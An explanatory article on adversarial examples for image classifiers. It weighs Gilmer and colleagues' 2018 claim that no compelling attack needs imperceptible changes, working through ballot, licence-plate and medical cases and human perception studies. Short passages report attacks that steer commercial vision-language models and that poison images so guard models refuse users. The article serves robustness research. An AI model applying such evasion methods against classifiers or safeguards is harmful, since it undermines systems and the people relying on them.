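# When an attacker on machine learning needs people not to notice the change

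## When does an attacker need people not to notice a change?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The input may be a photograph, a recording, an email or a program, and the attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. The subject drew wide attention after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a photograph too small for people to see could make an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories) label it differently. Much of the later research allows the attacker to change the input only a little, often too little for a human to notice. It is less clear whether real attackers face such a limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, could find no compelling attack that had to stay within it. Testing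 that claim means asking, for each attack, who looks at the altered input and what they do if something seems wrong.

### One classifier and the standard problem

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which changed a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the changed picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees the same panda (figures from *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists). The original photograph is the starting input, x, and the change is the perturbation, δ, so the model receives x + δ. No value in δ was larger than 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Such a cap is called the perturbation budget, ε.

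To find δ, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out for every pixel value whether raising it would increase or decrease the model's error. They then pushed each value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the cost that training tries to reduce, θ stands for the model's parameters and y is the correct label. They used a simple linear model to explain why such a small push works. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, the push shifts the total by εmn. The budget stays fixed, but n can be very large. A colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values, and that many tiny shifts in the same direction add up to a large one.

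The general form of the task, which most papers on defences adopt, is to choose the perturbation that maximises the model's error L without exceeding the budget:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a measure of the change's size, most often the largest change to any single pixel value. Researchers score a model by how often it still answers correctly against the strongest such attack they know how to make.

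Defenders have not solved the problem even for small budgets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Large commercial models that describe pictures in words are vulnerable too. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) made GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe a scene the attackers chose in up to 97% of attempts. They reached up to 93% without querying the target model while building the attack. They assume that their budget keeps the altered picture visually indistinguishable from the original.

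### Why anyone would want a small change

Researchers keep changes small partly for a reason unrelated to attackers. To score a model on an altered picture, they need to know its correct label, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the original picture's label still applies. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives this as the purpose of the perturbation budget, ε. It follows that ε should be as large as possible without altering the correct label, and he calls the idea that perturbations are kept small to be imperceptible "a common misconception".

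Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defend the convention of limiting attacks to small changes, but admit that it matches real threats poorly. They argue that a precise limit makes a defence falsifiable, and that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. They also list three motives for studying robustness: to stop an actual adversary, to find a system's worst case, and to measure how far machines still are from human abilities. Only the first involves an attacker who might need people not to notice the change.

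Researchers have nonetheless come to treat the convention as a description of attackers. In *The Attack Generator*, Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019) write that a "key premise" of an adversarial perturbation is that it is imperceptible or inconspicuous, and they list this among the adversary's goals. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already objected that researchers over-emphasise very small changes when they make arguments based on security.

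An attack has a stealth requirement if it fails, or gets the attacker punished, when a person notices the change. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes such an attack on guard models, which screen requests to an AI service and block the unsafe ones. The attacker alters harmless pictures so that a guard model flags them, then posts them publicly. Anyone who later attaches one to a request gets a refusal. The attack depends on people continuing to share the pictures, so the paper requires that users not detect the tampering.

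Under a quality requirement, a visible change makes the input worth less to its audience or owner, but people noticing it does not stop the attack. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who has to get past copy-detection software to stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid. The viewers know the stream is pirated, and they will put up with odd cropping or a border around the picture as long as they can follow the fight.

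Gilmer and colleagues grant that being hard to notice also has a weaker advantage in many of their examples. The attacker may find it easier to deny having done anything, or may be able to use the same trick for longer before someone discovers it. An attacker can weigh these benefits against others, and may still make a change that people can see if they are not available.

### A requirement may cost the attacker nothing

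An attacker may need to stay unnoticed without being held back by that need. A constraint is binding if relaxing it would let the attacker gain more. When the attacker has full knowledge of an undefended classifier, the need to stay unnoticed often isn't binding. The method in *AdvAD* (2025) succeeds almost 99.9% of the time while changing pixel values by at most 0.014 on average, or between three and four steps out of 255. Freedom to change the image visibly would raise that success rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

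Faint changes work less well outside the laboratory. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested attackers who can only send pictures to a classifier and read its confidence scores. In their view, a workable attack must escape human notice, survive image compression and evade automatic detectors, and they found that existing methods gain one of these properties by sacrificing another. The SimBA-DCT method hid its changes well from people, but after ordinary JPEG compression only 1.33% of its pictures kept all or nearly all of their effect, compared with 18.67% for the researchers' own method, which makes coarser changes.

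The clearest example is an attack on ballots. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) imagine an attacker who controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name, so that a classifier counts it as filled. They attacked research models, none of them used in US elections. Voters hold the ballot before anyone counts it, so the noise must not look like a mark. Six election-security experts examined printed samples and chose the noise levels they considered undetectable. When the limit applied to each pixel separately, the most common choice was a maximum change of 16 steps out of 255.

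At that level, the attack fooled one of the classifiers, a ResNet-20, on all 1,000 digital test bubbles, but on none after the researchers printed and scanned them. At 64 steps, which the experts thought visible, the printed attack worked on 44.4% of bubbles, and at the maximum it worked on 50%. That may be enough for the attacker, because half the test bubbles were blank and half were filled, and the classifiers often misread every bubble of one kind and none of the other. For this attacker, then, the limit on visibility is required, and it is binding only because the bubbles are printed.

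The same requirement hardly mattered against a different classifier, a transformer called CaiT. This result is for noise limited by its total size instead of pixel by pixel. Four of the six experts accepted a budget of 2 or more for that model. At a budget of 2, the printed attack fooled CaiT on 49.7% of bubbles, and raising the budget to 3 increased this only to 50%. The voters and their suspicions are the same for both classifiers, so the difference comes from how much an unnoticed change can already achieve against each one.

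An attacker may have to limit visible damage without having to make the change anywhere near invisible. Someone pirating a boxing match could crop the picture down to a corner of the ring, and the copyright software might well miss it, but nobody would watch. The pirate can change the picture only as much as viewers will tolerate, which is a great deal.

### Four questions to ask of an attack

Four questions help to decide whether an attacker needs people not to notice:

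1. Does a person see the input before the attack pays off?
2. Would that person act against the attacker?
3. Could they notice the change, because they have the original or a firm expectation of what the input should look like?
4. Is there no easier route, such as a visible but innocent-looking change, another starting input or a non-technical trick?

An attacker needs people not to notice a change only if the answers to all four questions are yes. The pirate's viewers see the stream and can tell that something is off, but they are on the pirate's side, so the second answer is no and the pirate only has to keep the quality acceptable. The doctored ballot is a better example of a real need. Voters see the ballot in time, have good reason to complain, and know what an empty bubble looks like even though they have never seen the printer's original file.

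The third question separates two standards that are easy to confuse. An altered input is indistinguishable if a person comparing it with the original cannot tell them apart. It is non-suspicious if it looks like an ordinary input of its kind, whether or not it resembles a particular original. For example, someone who finds a slightly grainy photograph of a dog online has no original to compare it with and no reason to expect a flawless picture. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* calls for imperceptible changes, but the scheme it describes seems to need only pictures that people will keep sharing, which gives the attacker much more room to alter them.

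The fourth question rules out many examples that sound alarming. In a common one, an attacker makes tiny alterations to a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. In other settings, the attacker can choose a different starting input. For example, someone who needs just one misclassified picture can look for one that the model already gets wrong and use it unchanged. The ballot case is less certain on this question than on the other three, because a person who controls a ballot printer may have cruder ways to spoil an election.

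### Three budgets

Even if all four answers are yes, it does not follow that the attacker should aim for strict invisibility. A larger budget makes the model more likely to err but also makes the change easier for a human to detect, so the attacker has to trade one against the other. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software library for such attacks, describes both effects for the method used on the panda.

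Suppose a hypothetical attacker can choose among three budgets. The budgets give a 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99 probability of fooling the model, and a 0.02, 0.20 and 0.90 probability that a person notices the change. If success is worth 1 and whether the person notices is independent of whether the model errs, the expected payoff is p(1 − cq), where p is the probability of fooling the model, q is the probability that the person notices, and c is the share of the value lost if they do.

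| Budget | Model errs (p) | Person notices (q) | Payoff if notice defeats the attack (c = 1) | Payoff if notice costs nothing (c = 0) | Payoff if notice costs a tenth of the value (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.588 | 0.60 | 0.599 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.882 |
| Large | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.901 |

When being noticed defeats the attack, the large budget is nearly useless, but the middle budget beats the small one. Although this attacker fully depends on stealth, it still does best with a change that one person in five will spot, because the small budget fails against the model so often. A rule that allowed only the small budget would leave the attacker 0.132 worse off, so the attacker has no reason to adopt strict invisibility.

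The large budget is best for the attacker when being noticed takes away none of the value, or only a tenth of it. With these numbers, the attacker switches to the middle budget once being noticed takes away more than about 13% of the value. Under a mild quality requirement, the attacker's best choice can therefore still be a change that nine in ten people would see.

Two changes to the example would favour the small budget. The first is a penalty for being noticed, whether or not the model was fooled. If notice both defeats the attack and brings this penalty, the small budget becomes the best choice once the penalty exceeds about 0.73 of the value of success, so an attacker who risks prison for a modest gain has good reason to be very careful. The second is a weaker model. If the small budget fooled the model 99.9% of the time, it would yield 0.979 with no penalty, while the middle budget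 could never yield more than 0.80, however well it worked against the model, so the attacker must avoid notice and loses almost nothing by doing so.

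## What did Gilmer and colleagues claim in 2018, and on what grounds?

Gilmer and four colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper with the panda, published their critique in July 2018, when many researchers were designing defences against small changes to a model's input and giving security as the reason. They counted well over fifty recent papers that used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may alter it only within a fixed perturbation budget. Hardly any of these papers discussed a real system that someone might attack in this way. Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security should give readers at least one convincing example of an attacker who has to follow them, and they tried to find one.

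### Five classes of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what each attacker may submit to the model. The categories differ in whether the attacker can choose the starting input and in what the finished input must still do or look like.

| Class | Starting input | What the finished input must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Given to the attacker | A person cannot tell it from the original | The altered panda photograph, a laboratory case |
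| Content-preserving | Given to the attacker | It still shows the same thing | A pirated stream of one particular boxing match |
| Non-suspicious | Attacker's choice | A person takes it for a real input | A banned visitor's disguise that passes for an ordinary face |
| Content-constrained | Attacker's choice | It carries some required content or function | A spam email that still advertises the product |
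| Unconstrained | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Anything that makes a stolen phone's face recognition unlock it |

People easily overlook the difference between an input the attacker is given and one the attacker chooses. A spammer who puts an advertisement into an image builds that image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. The guards also have nothing to compare the banned visitor's disguise with, because they never see the face under it.

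An attacker who may crop, recolour or scribble on a picture can still choose an invisible change if that works best, so the extra freedom cannot hurt them. Testing a defence only against invisible changes therefore covers a small part of what a pirate can do.

Later researchers adopted the scheme. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know about their targets, uses all five classes and reports that research began with the two classes in which the attacker is given a starting input. Research has since spread to non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs.

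### What they could not find

Gilmer and colleagues described plausible attackers for four of the classes, and real attackers for several. For the remaining class, they wrote that they "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". They had looked for a real product, service or system that was worth attacking and where this constraint captured the important parts of the threat.

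Gilmer and colleagues reported the result of a search up to the time of writing. They offered no proof that an attack which depends on people not noticing the change cannot exist, and they twice allowed that one might emerge. If one did, they wanted researchers to study that particular case rather than a broad range of hypothetical ones. They also did not call such attacks rare, and they had not counted attacks to estimate their frequency.

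They also accepted that some attackers need to hide. Their non-suspicious class consists of attackers who must avoid alarming a human observer, and they granted that being hard to notice often helps attackers who could manage without it.

Readers can easily mistake this for a stronger claim. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (October 2018), a sympathetic blog post, quotes the original sentence but also says that "there is no attack that is enabled by this imperceptibility". A single counterexample would refute that claim, but would only make the original sentence out of date.

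### The stories defenders told

Papers on defences sometimes mentioned an attacker, but they repeated the same few scenarios. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether a person with the stated goal would make a small change to the model's input or use a method that involves no machine learning.

Besides knocking a stop sign over, an attacker can put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. The best-known research attack on stop signs, by Ivan Evtimov and colleagues, was supposed to motivate the rule that changes must be subtle, but its own changes were easy to notice. Self-driving cars also have to cope with signs that blow over in the wind and with pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them. Carlini and colleagues, who defend research on small changes, doubt the stop sign scenario for a different reason, which is that few people stand to make money by harming self-driving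 cars.

One objection is that someone will notice a defaced sign and report it. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, answers that nobody can watch every input and that an attacker can wait until no one is looking. He concludes that there is "no point in assuming imperceptibility". His answer is convincing for his other example, a system that verifies millions of faces automatically, because having a person check each one would defeat the purpose. It is less convincing for a road sign, which the attacker may put up unseen at night but which people will drive past the next morning. Gilmer and colleagues say that subtlety would sometimes strengthen this attack, but they deny that the attacker depends on it.

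Malware is a simpler case, in which human perception hardly matters. The attacker needs a program that runs and does its damage, and has no reason to start from a randomly chosen malicious file or to limit how many of its features change. Some viruses already encrypt their harmful part and randomise the routine that decrypts it. Two of the defence papers nevertheless assumed the attacker would alter only a few features.

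Face recognition at a checkpoint does involve a human observer. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had designed glasses that made a recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a guard beside the camera, who may compare the person at the gate with the photograph the system returns. The guard would then see that the person wearing the glasses doesn't match the photograph, so an intruder would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that fools the guard as well. If the guard never makes the comparison, the intruder only has to look like an ordinary visitor. In either case, it doesn't matter how closely the disguised face resembles the intruder's own.

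Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had suggested altering a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. But a bank employee who later looks at the machine's picture of the cheque will see that the amounts differ. Because a subtle alteration leaves the true amount legible, it helps the bank reverse the payment. An ordinary forgery, in which the cheque visibly shows the larger sum, may serve the thief better.

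### Licence plates, then and now

A driver who alters a licence plate to fool traffic cameras gains little if software misreads the plate but people can still read it, because people can review the photographs behind traffic fines and anyone fined by mistake can contest the fine. The driver needs a photograph that nobody can read, and Gilmer and colleagues suggest a clear spray intended to overexpose the plate, a retractable cover or fake mud. They do see a reason to keep the change hard to notice, since the driver would want the plate to look normal if the police stopped the car for something else.

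That argument depends on a person checking the photograph. It is weaker for the camera networks that now record every passing car in many American towns, because a misreading there may not lead to a fine that someone could dispute. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* describes patterns that the musician and engineer Benn Jordan developed. People can still read a plate with these patterns on it, but plate-reading software misreads it or misses it. One version is a decal with small dots that, in the opinion of the car news site Carscoops, most people could not spot without help.

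A driver in Florida would have good reason to want no one to notice the dots. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly fit a plate with something that interferes with recording its details. The penalty is a $500 fine and up to 60 days in jail, according to WIOD's *New License Plate Law Imposes Stricter Penalties For Obscured Plates* (2025). The law also covers coatings and devices that obscure a plate, so drivers who use the spray or the retractable cover face the same risk.

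People still use cruder methods, as Gilmer and colleagues would expect. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes a protester who blocks a camera by holding up a sign on a rake, an idea he took from a man in Florida with a pool skimmer. This blocks only one camera, and only while he stands there, so a driver who wants to cross a city unrecorded needs something that travels with the car.

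Of the five stories, this one now comes closest to a real stealth requirement. A police officer may see the plate, knows what a plate should look like and can punish the driver. Still, the dots only have to go unnoticed at a glance, which is easier than passing a comparison with an untouched plate. Jordan has suggested that a driver might instead confuse the software with a patterned plate holder and leave the plate itself alone. If that worked, everyone could see the pattern and take it for decoration.

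### An attack that changes nothing

Gilmer and colleagues also describe the test-set attack, in which the attacker submits an ordinary input without perturbing it and hopes that the model gets it wrong. Every defence they surveyed makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, so every one is vulnerable. Many make more such mistakes than an undefended model, so they are more vulnerable to this attack than having no defence.

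The robust CIFAR-10 model in the previous section, which misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, gives a sense of scale. For a single attempt, a small change is clearly worth making, because it nearly quadruples the error rate. But if the attacker can submit k pictures drawn at random and needs only one error, the chance of success without any changes is

1 − (1 − 0.064)ᵏ

which comes to 28% for five pictures and 73% for twenty. A few extra attempts make up for having no perturbation.

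Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for people who had, for fun, fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. They found that people had succeeded with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. These users had no access to the model's workings and presumably no special knowledge of machine learning. Modern Descartes concludes that the owner of such a system should worry first about "an army of internet trolls" trying silly things.

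The test-set attack doesn't help someone who wants to post one particular photograph, because the model's mistakes on other photographs are no use to them. A website may also ban a user after the first failed attempt. But the attack shows that someone who can choose the input and try repeatedly doesn't need small changes.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about what follows for defenders, and the paper gives his view a subsection of its own. The number of errors a model makes on ordinary inputs matters less for security, he argues, than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. The one-step method behind the panda picture produces an error almost every time on most undefended models. A defence against it may therefore be worth some loss of ordinary accuracy, depending on how often attackers turn up. If they supply a share r of all inputs, then

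overall accuracy = (1 − r) × accuracy on ordinary inputs + r × accuracy under attack

In an example taken from earlier work, one defended model beats the undefended model only if r is at least 7.1%. A second defended model is not the best choice at any value of r. The calculation assumes that attackers use small changes, so the 7.1% threshold does not apply if they use something else.

### A strong defence and a random line

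Gilmer and colleagues illustrated how much the choice of rules matters with a defence that had held up under the usual rules. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Their model resisted changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within that limit.

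Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and required only that the digit stay recognisable. They treated every pixel brighter than 0.7 as foreground, along with any pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of one. The attacker could change the rest of the image, the background, at will. The model's accuracy against this attack was 0%. The altered images have obvious clutter around the digit, but no person would mistake a 3 for an 8 because of it.

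They then tried a method that needs no knowledge of the model. They drew a line across the image at a random angle, checked the model's answer and repeated this until the model made a mistake. The median number of attempts was six.

A larger perturbation budget would not fix the defence. The background changes are so big that a budget wide enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, and a model would be wrong to give all of those the same label. Robustness to small changes thus gave no protection against an attacker who doesn't mind the change being noticed. Gilmer and colleagues used the digits as a stand-in for abusive images that someone wants to get past a filter, but an experiment on handwritten digits cannot show whether real attackers mind.

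### How much an empty search can establish

Gilmer and colleagues' conclusion depends on how thoroughly they searched for examples, and they describe no systematic method. They call their scenarios sketches and "only a first, cursory step". Much of their material came from the papers they were criticising, which seldom discuss real attackers. Their failure to find a good example there is strong evidence that those papers lacked a motivation, but weaker evidence about what attackers need.

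Gilmer and colleagues do not discuss a possible example, published three months earlier, of an attacker who needs the change to go unnoticed. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) imagine an insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms the diagnosis from a photograph. A dishonest dermatologist adds faint noise to photographs of borderline cases. A human reviewer sees nothing odd and cannot easily say that the diagnosis is wrong, because experts often disagree about such cases. The dermatologist also can't just send in another patient's picture, because medical images can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints and the insurer could check it against the patient's earlier ones.

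That last detail rules out the easier alternative that undermines so many other examples. Finlayson and colleagues also showed that, with full knowledge of their three diagnostic models, they could reduce accuracy from between 87% and 95% to zero using changes too faint to see. Visible patches reduced it to below 1%, so any need for faintness comes entirely from the human reviewer. But the insurer's rule was hypothetical, and the reviewer would see only the doctored photograph, so it would have to look like an ordinary medical image but not be indistinguishable from the original.

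The word "required" is also strict. If a visible change would have worked for a week, the attack is not a counterexample, even if an unnoticed change gives the attacker months of extra use. Indistinguishability makes most sense as a requirement when somebody has the original or knows exactly what it looked like, which is true of few attacks, whatever the attacker needs to hide.

The five classes also leave a gap. An attacker who controls a ballot printer can't choose the starting input, because election officials have fixed the design, but the altered bubble only has to look empty to a voter. A driver who puts dots on a licence plate is in the same position. Neither attack fits the non-suspicious class, which lets the attacker submit anything that looks real, or the content-preserving class, which allows marks that a voter or a police officer would spot at once. When the original is as plain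 as an empty bubble, looking ordinary is nearly the same as looking unchanged. A strict reader can say that neither attack requires indistinguishability, while a more generous one could say that both nearly do.

The search covered the systems of 2018, and newer systems have created other cases in which an attacker may need people not to notice the change. In 2018 the attacker usually submitted the altered input personally. The attack on guard models in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* instead relies on unsuspecting people to pass along an altered picture with whatever text they like, and they may reject the picture if it looks wrong.

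### Early readers

The early response was mostly agreement, apart from an objection about ad blocking. The review *Adversarial Examples*, which appeared within months, says that the demand that changes be tiny "adds clutter to the field" until someone finds a real scenario for it. The review keeps the demand only as a way to check that a model can tolerate sensor wear and other small accidental changes. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks ?*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, speculates that researchers chose the problem because it fits into one short equation and requires no knowledge of any particular application.

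In 2019, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks urged the field to study a wider range of changes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who work on small changes, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They agreed that changes within a small budget are "a very small subset" of those a model should withstand, but they study small changes because these show that models rely on patterns people cannot see. That reason does not depend on there being an attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues had recommended presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security.

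In Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #28* (2018), a contributor who signs as Dan H called the paper his favourite of the year but suggested a possible exception. He thought imperceptible changes might make sense for people who alter their own Facebook photographs to defeat face detection. These people can't start from a different picture, because they want to share that particular one, and they care how it looks. But the software is still fooled if a friend notices odd speckling, so the example may show only that people want their photographs to look good.

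## How can one tell whether people notice a change?

The researchers who attacked ballots showed printed samples to six experts before deciding how much noise would go unnoticed. Most researchers instead pick a numerical distance between the original and the altered picture, and assume that people will miss any change below some limit. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured changes pixel by pixel. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none offered evidence that the measure matches what people see.

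### Adding up pixel changes

The usual distances are called ℓp norms. Two of them matter most here, and both start from the list of changes δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ to the picture's n values:

ℓ2 distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

ℓ∞ distance: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The ℓ2 distance measures the total size of the change, the ℓ∞ distance measures the biggest change to any single value, and the ℓ0 distance counts how many values changed. None of them depends on where the changed pixels are or whether they form a pattern.

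Suppose a picture 100 pixels square is made of vertical stripes one pixel wide that alternate between black (0) and white (1). Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, so all 10,000 values change by 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √10,000 = 100. The two pictures look the same to a person. If every pixel of a plain grey picture of the same size is brightened by 2/255, the ℓ2 distance is 100 × 2/255, or about 0.78.

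As with the handwritten digits, a larger perturbation budget doesn't help. The greatest possible distance between two pictures of this size is 100, so a budget of 100 would allow any picture. Gilmer and colleagues similarly note that shifting an ordinary photograph by one pixel is subtle but produces a large distance, and that pictures equally far from an original can range from nearly identical to obviously different.

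The distances can also be small for changes that people notice. Borji notes that removing a few important edges can alter what people see while barely changing the ℓp distance. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, point out that distances between red, green and blue values match perceived colour differences poorly. When they recoloured a picture using those values, bright green patches appeared. The same attack looked more natural with a colour scale designed to match human vision.

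### Comparing patterns and features

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two pictures one small window at a time and averages the results. For windows x and y,

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical pictures score 1. Researchers who want a distance often use DSSIM, which is (1 − SSIM)/2 and equals 0 for identical pictures. Fawkes, a tool that protects face photographs from recognition software, uses DSSIM to limit how much it changes a photograph.

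SSIM gives the brightened grey picture a sensible score of about 0.9999. But the shifted stripes score close to −1, the lowest possible value, because every pixel that is bright in one picture is dark in the other. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports similar failures with real photographs. A picture of a horse and a slightly moved and rotated copy scored only 0.36. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version made by swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, but 0.87 against a copy with random noise added, which still showed the same person.

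LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares pictures by how a neural network responds to them. A program feeds both pictures to an image classifier, records the activations at several layers, rescales them so that no layer dominates by its size, and joins them into one long list φ. The distance is then

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure and tested it on 484,000 human judgments. In most of these, a person saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. Network features predicted the choices much better than ℓ2 or SSIM did. ℓ2 does worse partly because blurring looks like a big change to people but produces a small ℓ2 distance.

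An attacker can also fool this network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes changes that people can hardly see but that reverse which of two pictures a metric rates as closer to an original. LPIPS is therefore less reliable when someone has designed a change to exploit it. Glaze, a tool that protects artists from imitation by image generators, still uses LPIPS to limit the size of its changes, since no formula avoids every such problem.

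### Making people choose

The alternative is to ask people. "Do you see a change?" is a poor question because the answer depends both on how well someone sees the change and on how willing they are to say so. In a two-alternative forced-choice test, the viewer sees an original and an altered picture and must say which is altered, guessing if necessary. This removes most of the effect of the viewer's willingness to report a change.

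Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgments, assumes that each picture gives the viewer an impression of having been altered, and that its strength varies randomly from one look to the next. The impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve's centre is 0 for an original and d′ ("d-prime") for an altered picture, so d′ measures how well the viewer can tell them apart. The viewer picks whichever picture gives the stronger impression. The difference between two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

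proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A viewer who sees no difference has a d′ of 0 and is right 50% of the time. A d′ of 1 gives about 76%, and a d′ of 2 gives about 92%.

A viewer who sees one picture and answers yes or no has to decide how strong an impression counts as a yes. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, write the chance of a yes as 1 − Φ(λ − d′), where λ is the viewer's cut-off and d′ is their sensitivity to the change. Suppose three people have a d′ of 1, but wrongly say yes to 2.5%, 10% and 40% of untouched pictures. They will report the altered picture 17%, 39% and 77% of the time, though all three would score 76% in a forced-choice test.

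### An inspector and someone scrolling past

Both d′ and the cut-off depend on the situation. d′ is higher when viewers have the original and enough time to compare. The cut-off is lower when they are looking for tampering, because they will act on a weaker impression. Gilmer and colleagues give time and motivation as reasons why no fixed distance can define indistinguishability.

An inspector who holds the original might have a d′ of 2 and be willing to flag one untouched picture in five for a second look. That inspector would flag 88% of the altered pictures. Someone scrolling past the same pictures on a phone might have a d′ of 0.5 and find only one untouched picture in a hundred suspicious. That person would notice about 3% of the altered ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the viewer's purpose matters. If the inspector kept the same d′ but flagged only one untouched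 picture in a hundred, the share of altered pictures flagged would fall from 88% to 37%. Even 3% may be too high for someone scrolling, since the formula assumes that they judge every picture.

Whether people notice the shifted stripes also depends on the task. The two copies look alike side by side, but someone who switches between them on a screen may see the stripes jump.

### What the human studies found

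Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people online to name what they saw in very small pictures of either handwritten digits or the everyday objects and animals in CIFAR-10. Some people saw originals, some saw pictures altered to fool a model, and others saw pictures altered by a similar distance to fool both the model and people. A member of the team edited the digits in the last group by hand.

| Distance from the original | Originals named correctly | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool people too |
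|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0: about 4 to 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2: 6 (objects and animals) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞: 0.1 (objects and animals) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A small ℓp distance therefore does not guarantee that people still see the same thing in the picture, let alone that they notice no change. But the limits were generous, since an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 allows each pixel value to change by about 25 steps out of 255, about three times the common limit of 8. Ordinary attacks are also not designed to mislead people.

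The study also measured whether people could still recognize the content, not whether they noticed a change. Someone can correctly name a 7 and still see stray pixels around it. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a different test is needed to find out whether airport security staff would spot a disguise.

Sen and colleagues tested this directly by having viewers press an arrow key to strengthen a change to a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat until they could just see it. Viewers could return to the original at any time. On the cat, the researchers altered 288 red values, either scattered across the picture or concentrated around the eyes. Viewers typically noticed the scattered change at 62 steps and the change around the eyes at 37. In this comparison, every ℓp distance depends only on how many values are altered and by how many steps, so no choice of p can explain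 the gap.

Other results fit the formulas just as badly. Viewers typically noticed a change to a large central square of the panda at a strength of 6 steps, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5 steps. Changing more pixels made the change harder to see, perhaps because the square had a visible edge. SSIM and distances between a neural network's features did not fit the viewers' judgments either. The ℓ3 distance, which researchers rarely use, fit best, but the ℓ3 distance at which people noticed a change still varied a great deal.

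LPIPS did better in a later study. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed people one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another picture for a second, and asked whether the two pictures were the same. The researchers tested seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and collected about 1,000 answers for every combination. The average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference, more strongly than ℓ2 or SSIM did.

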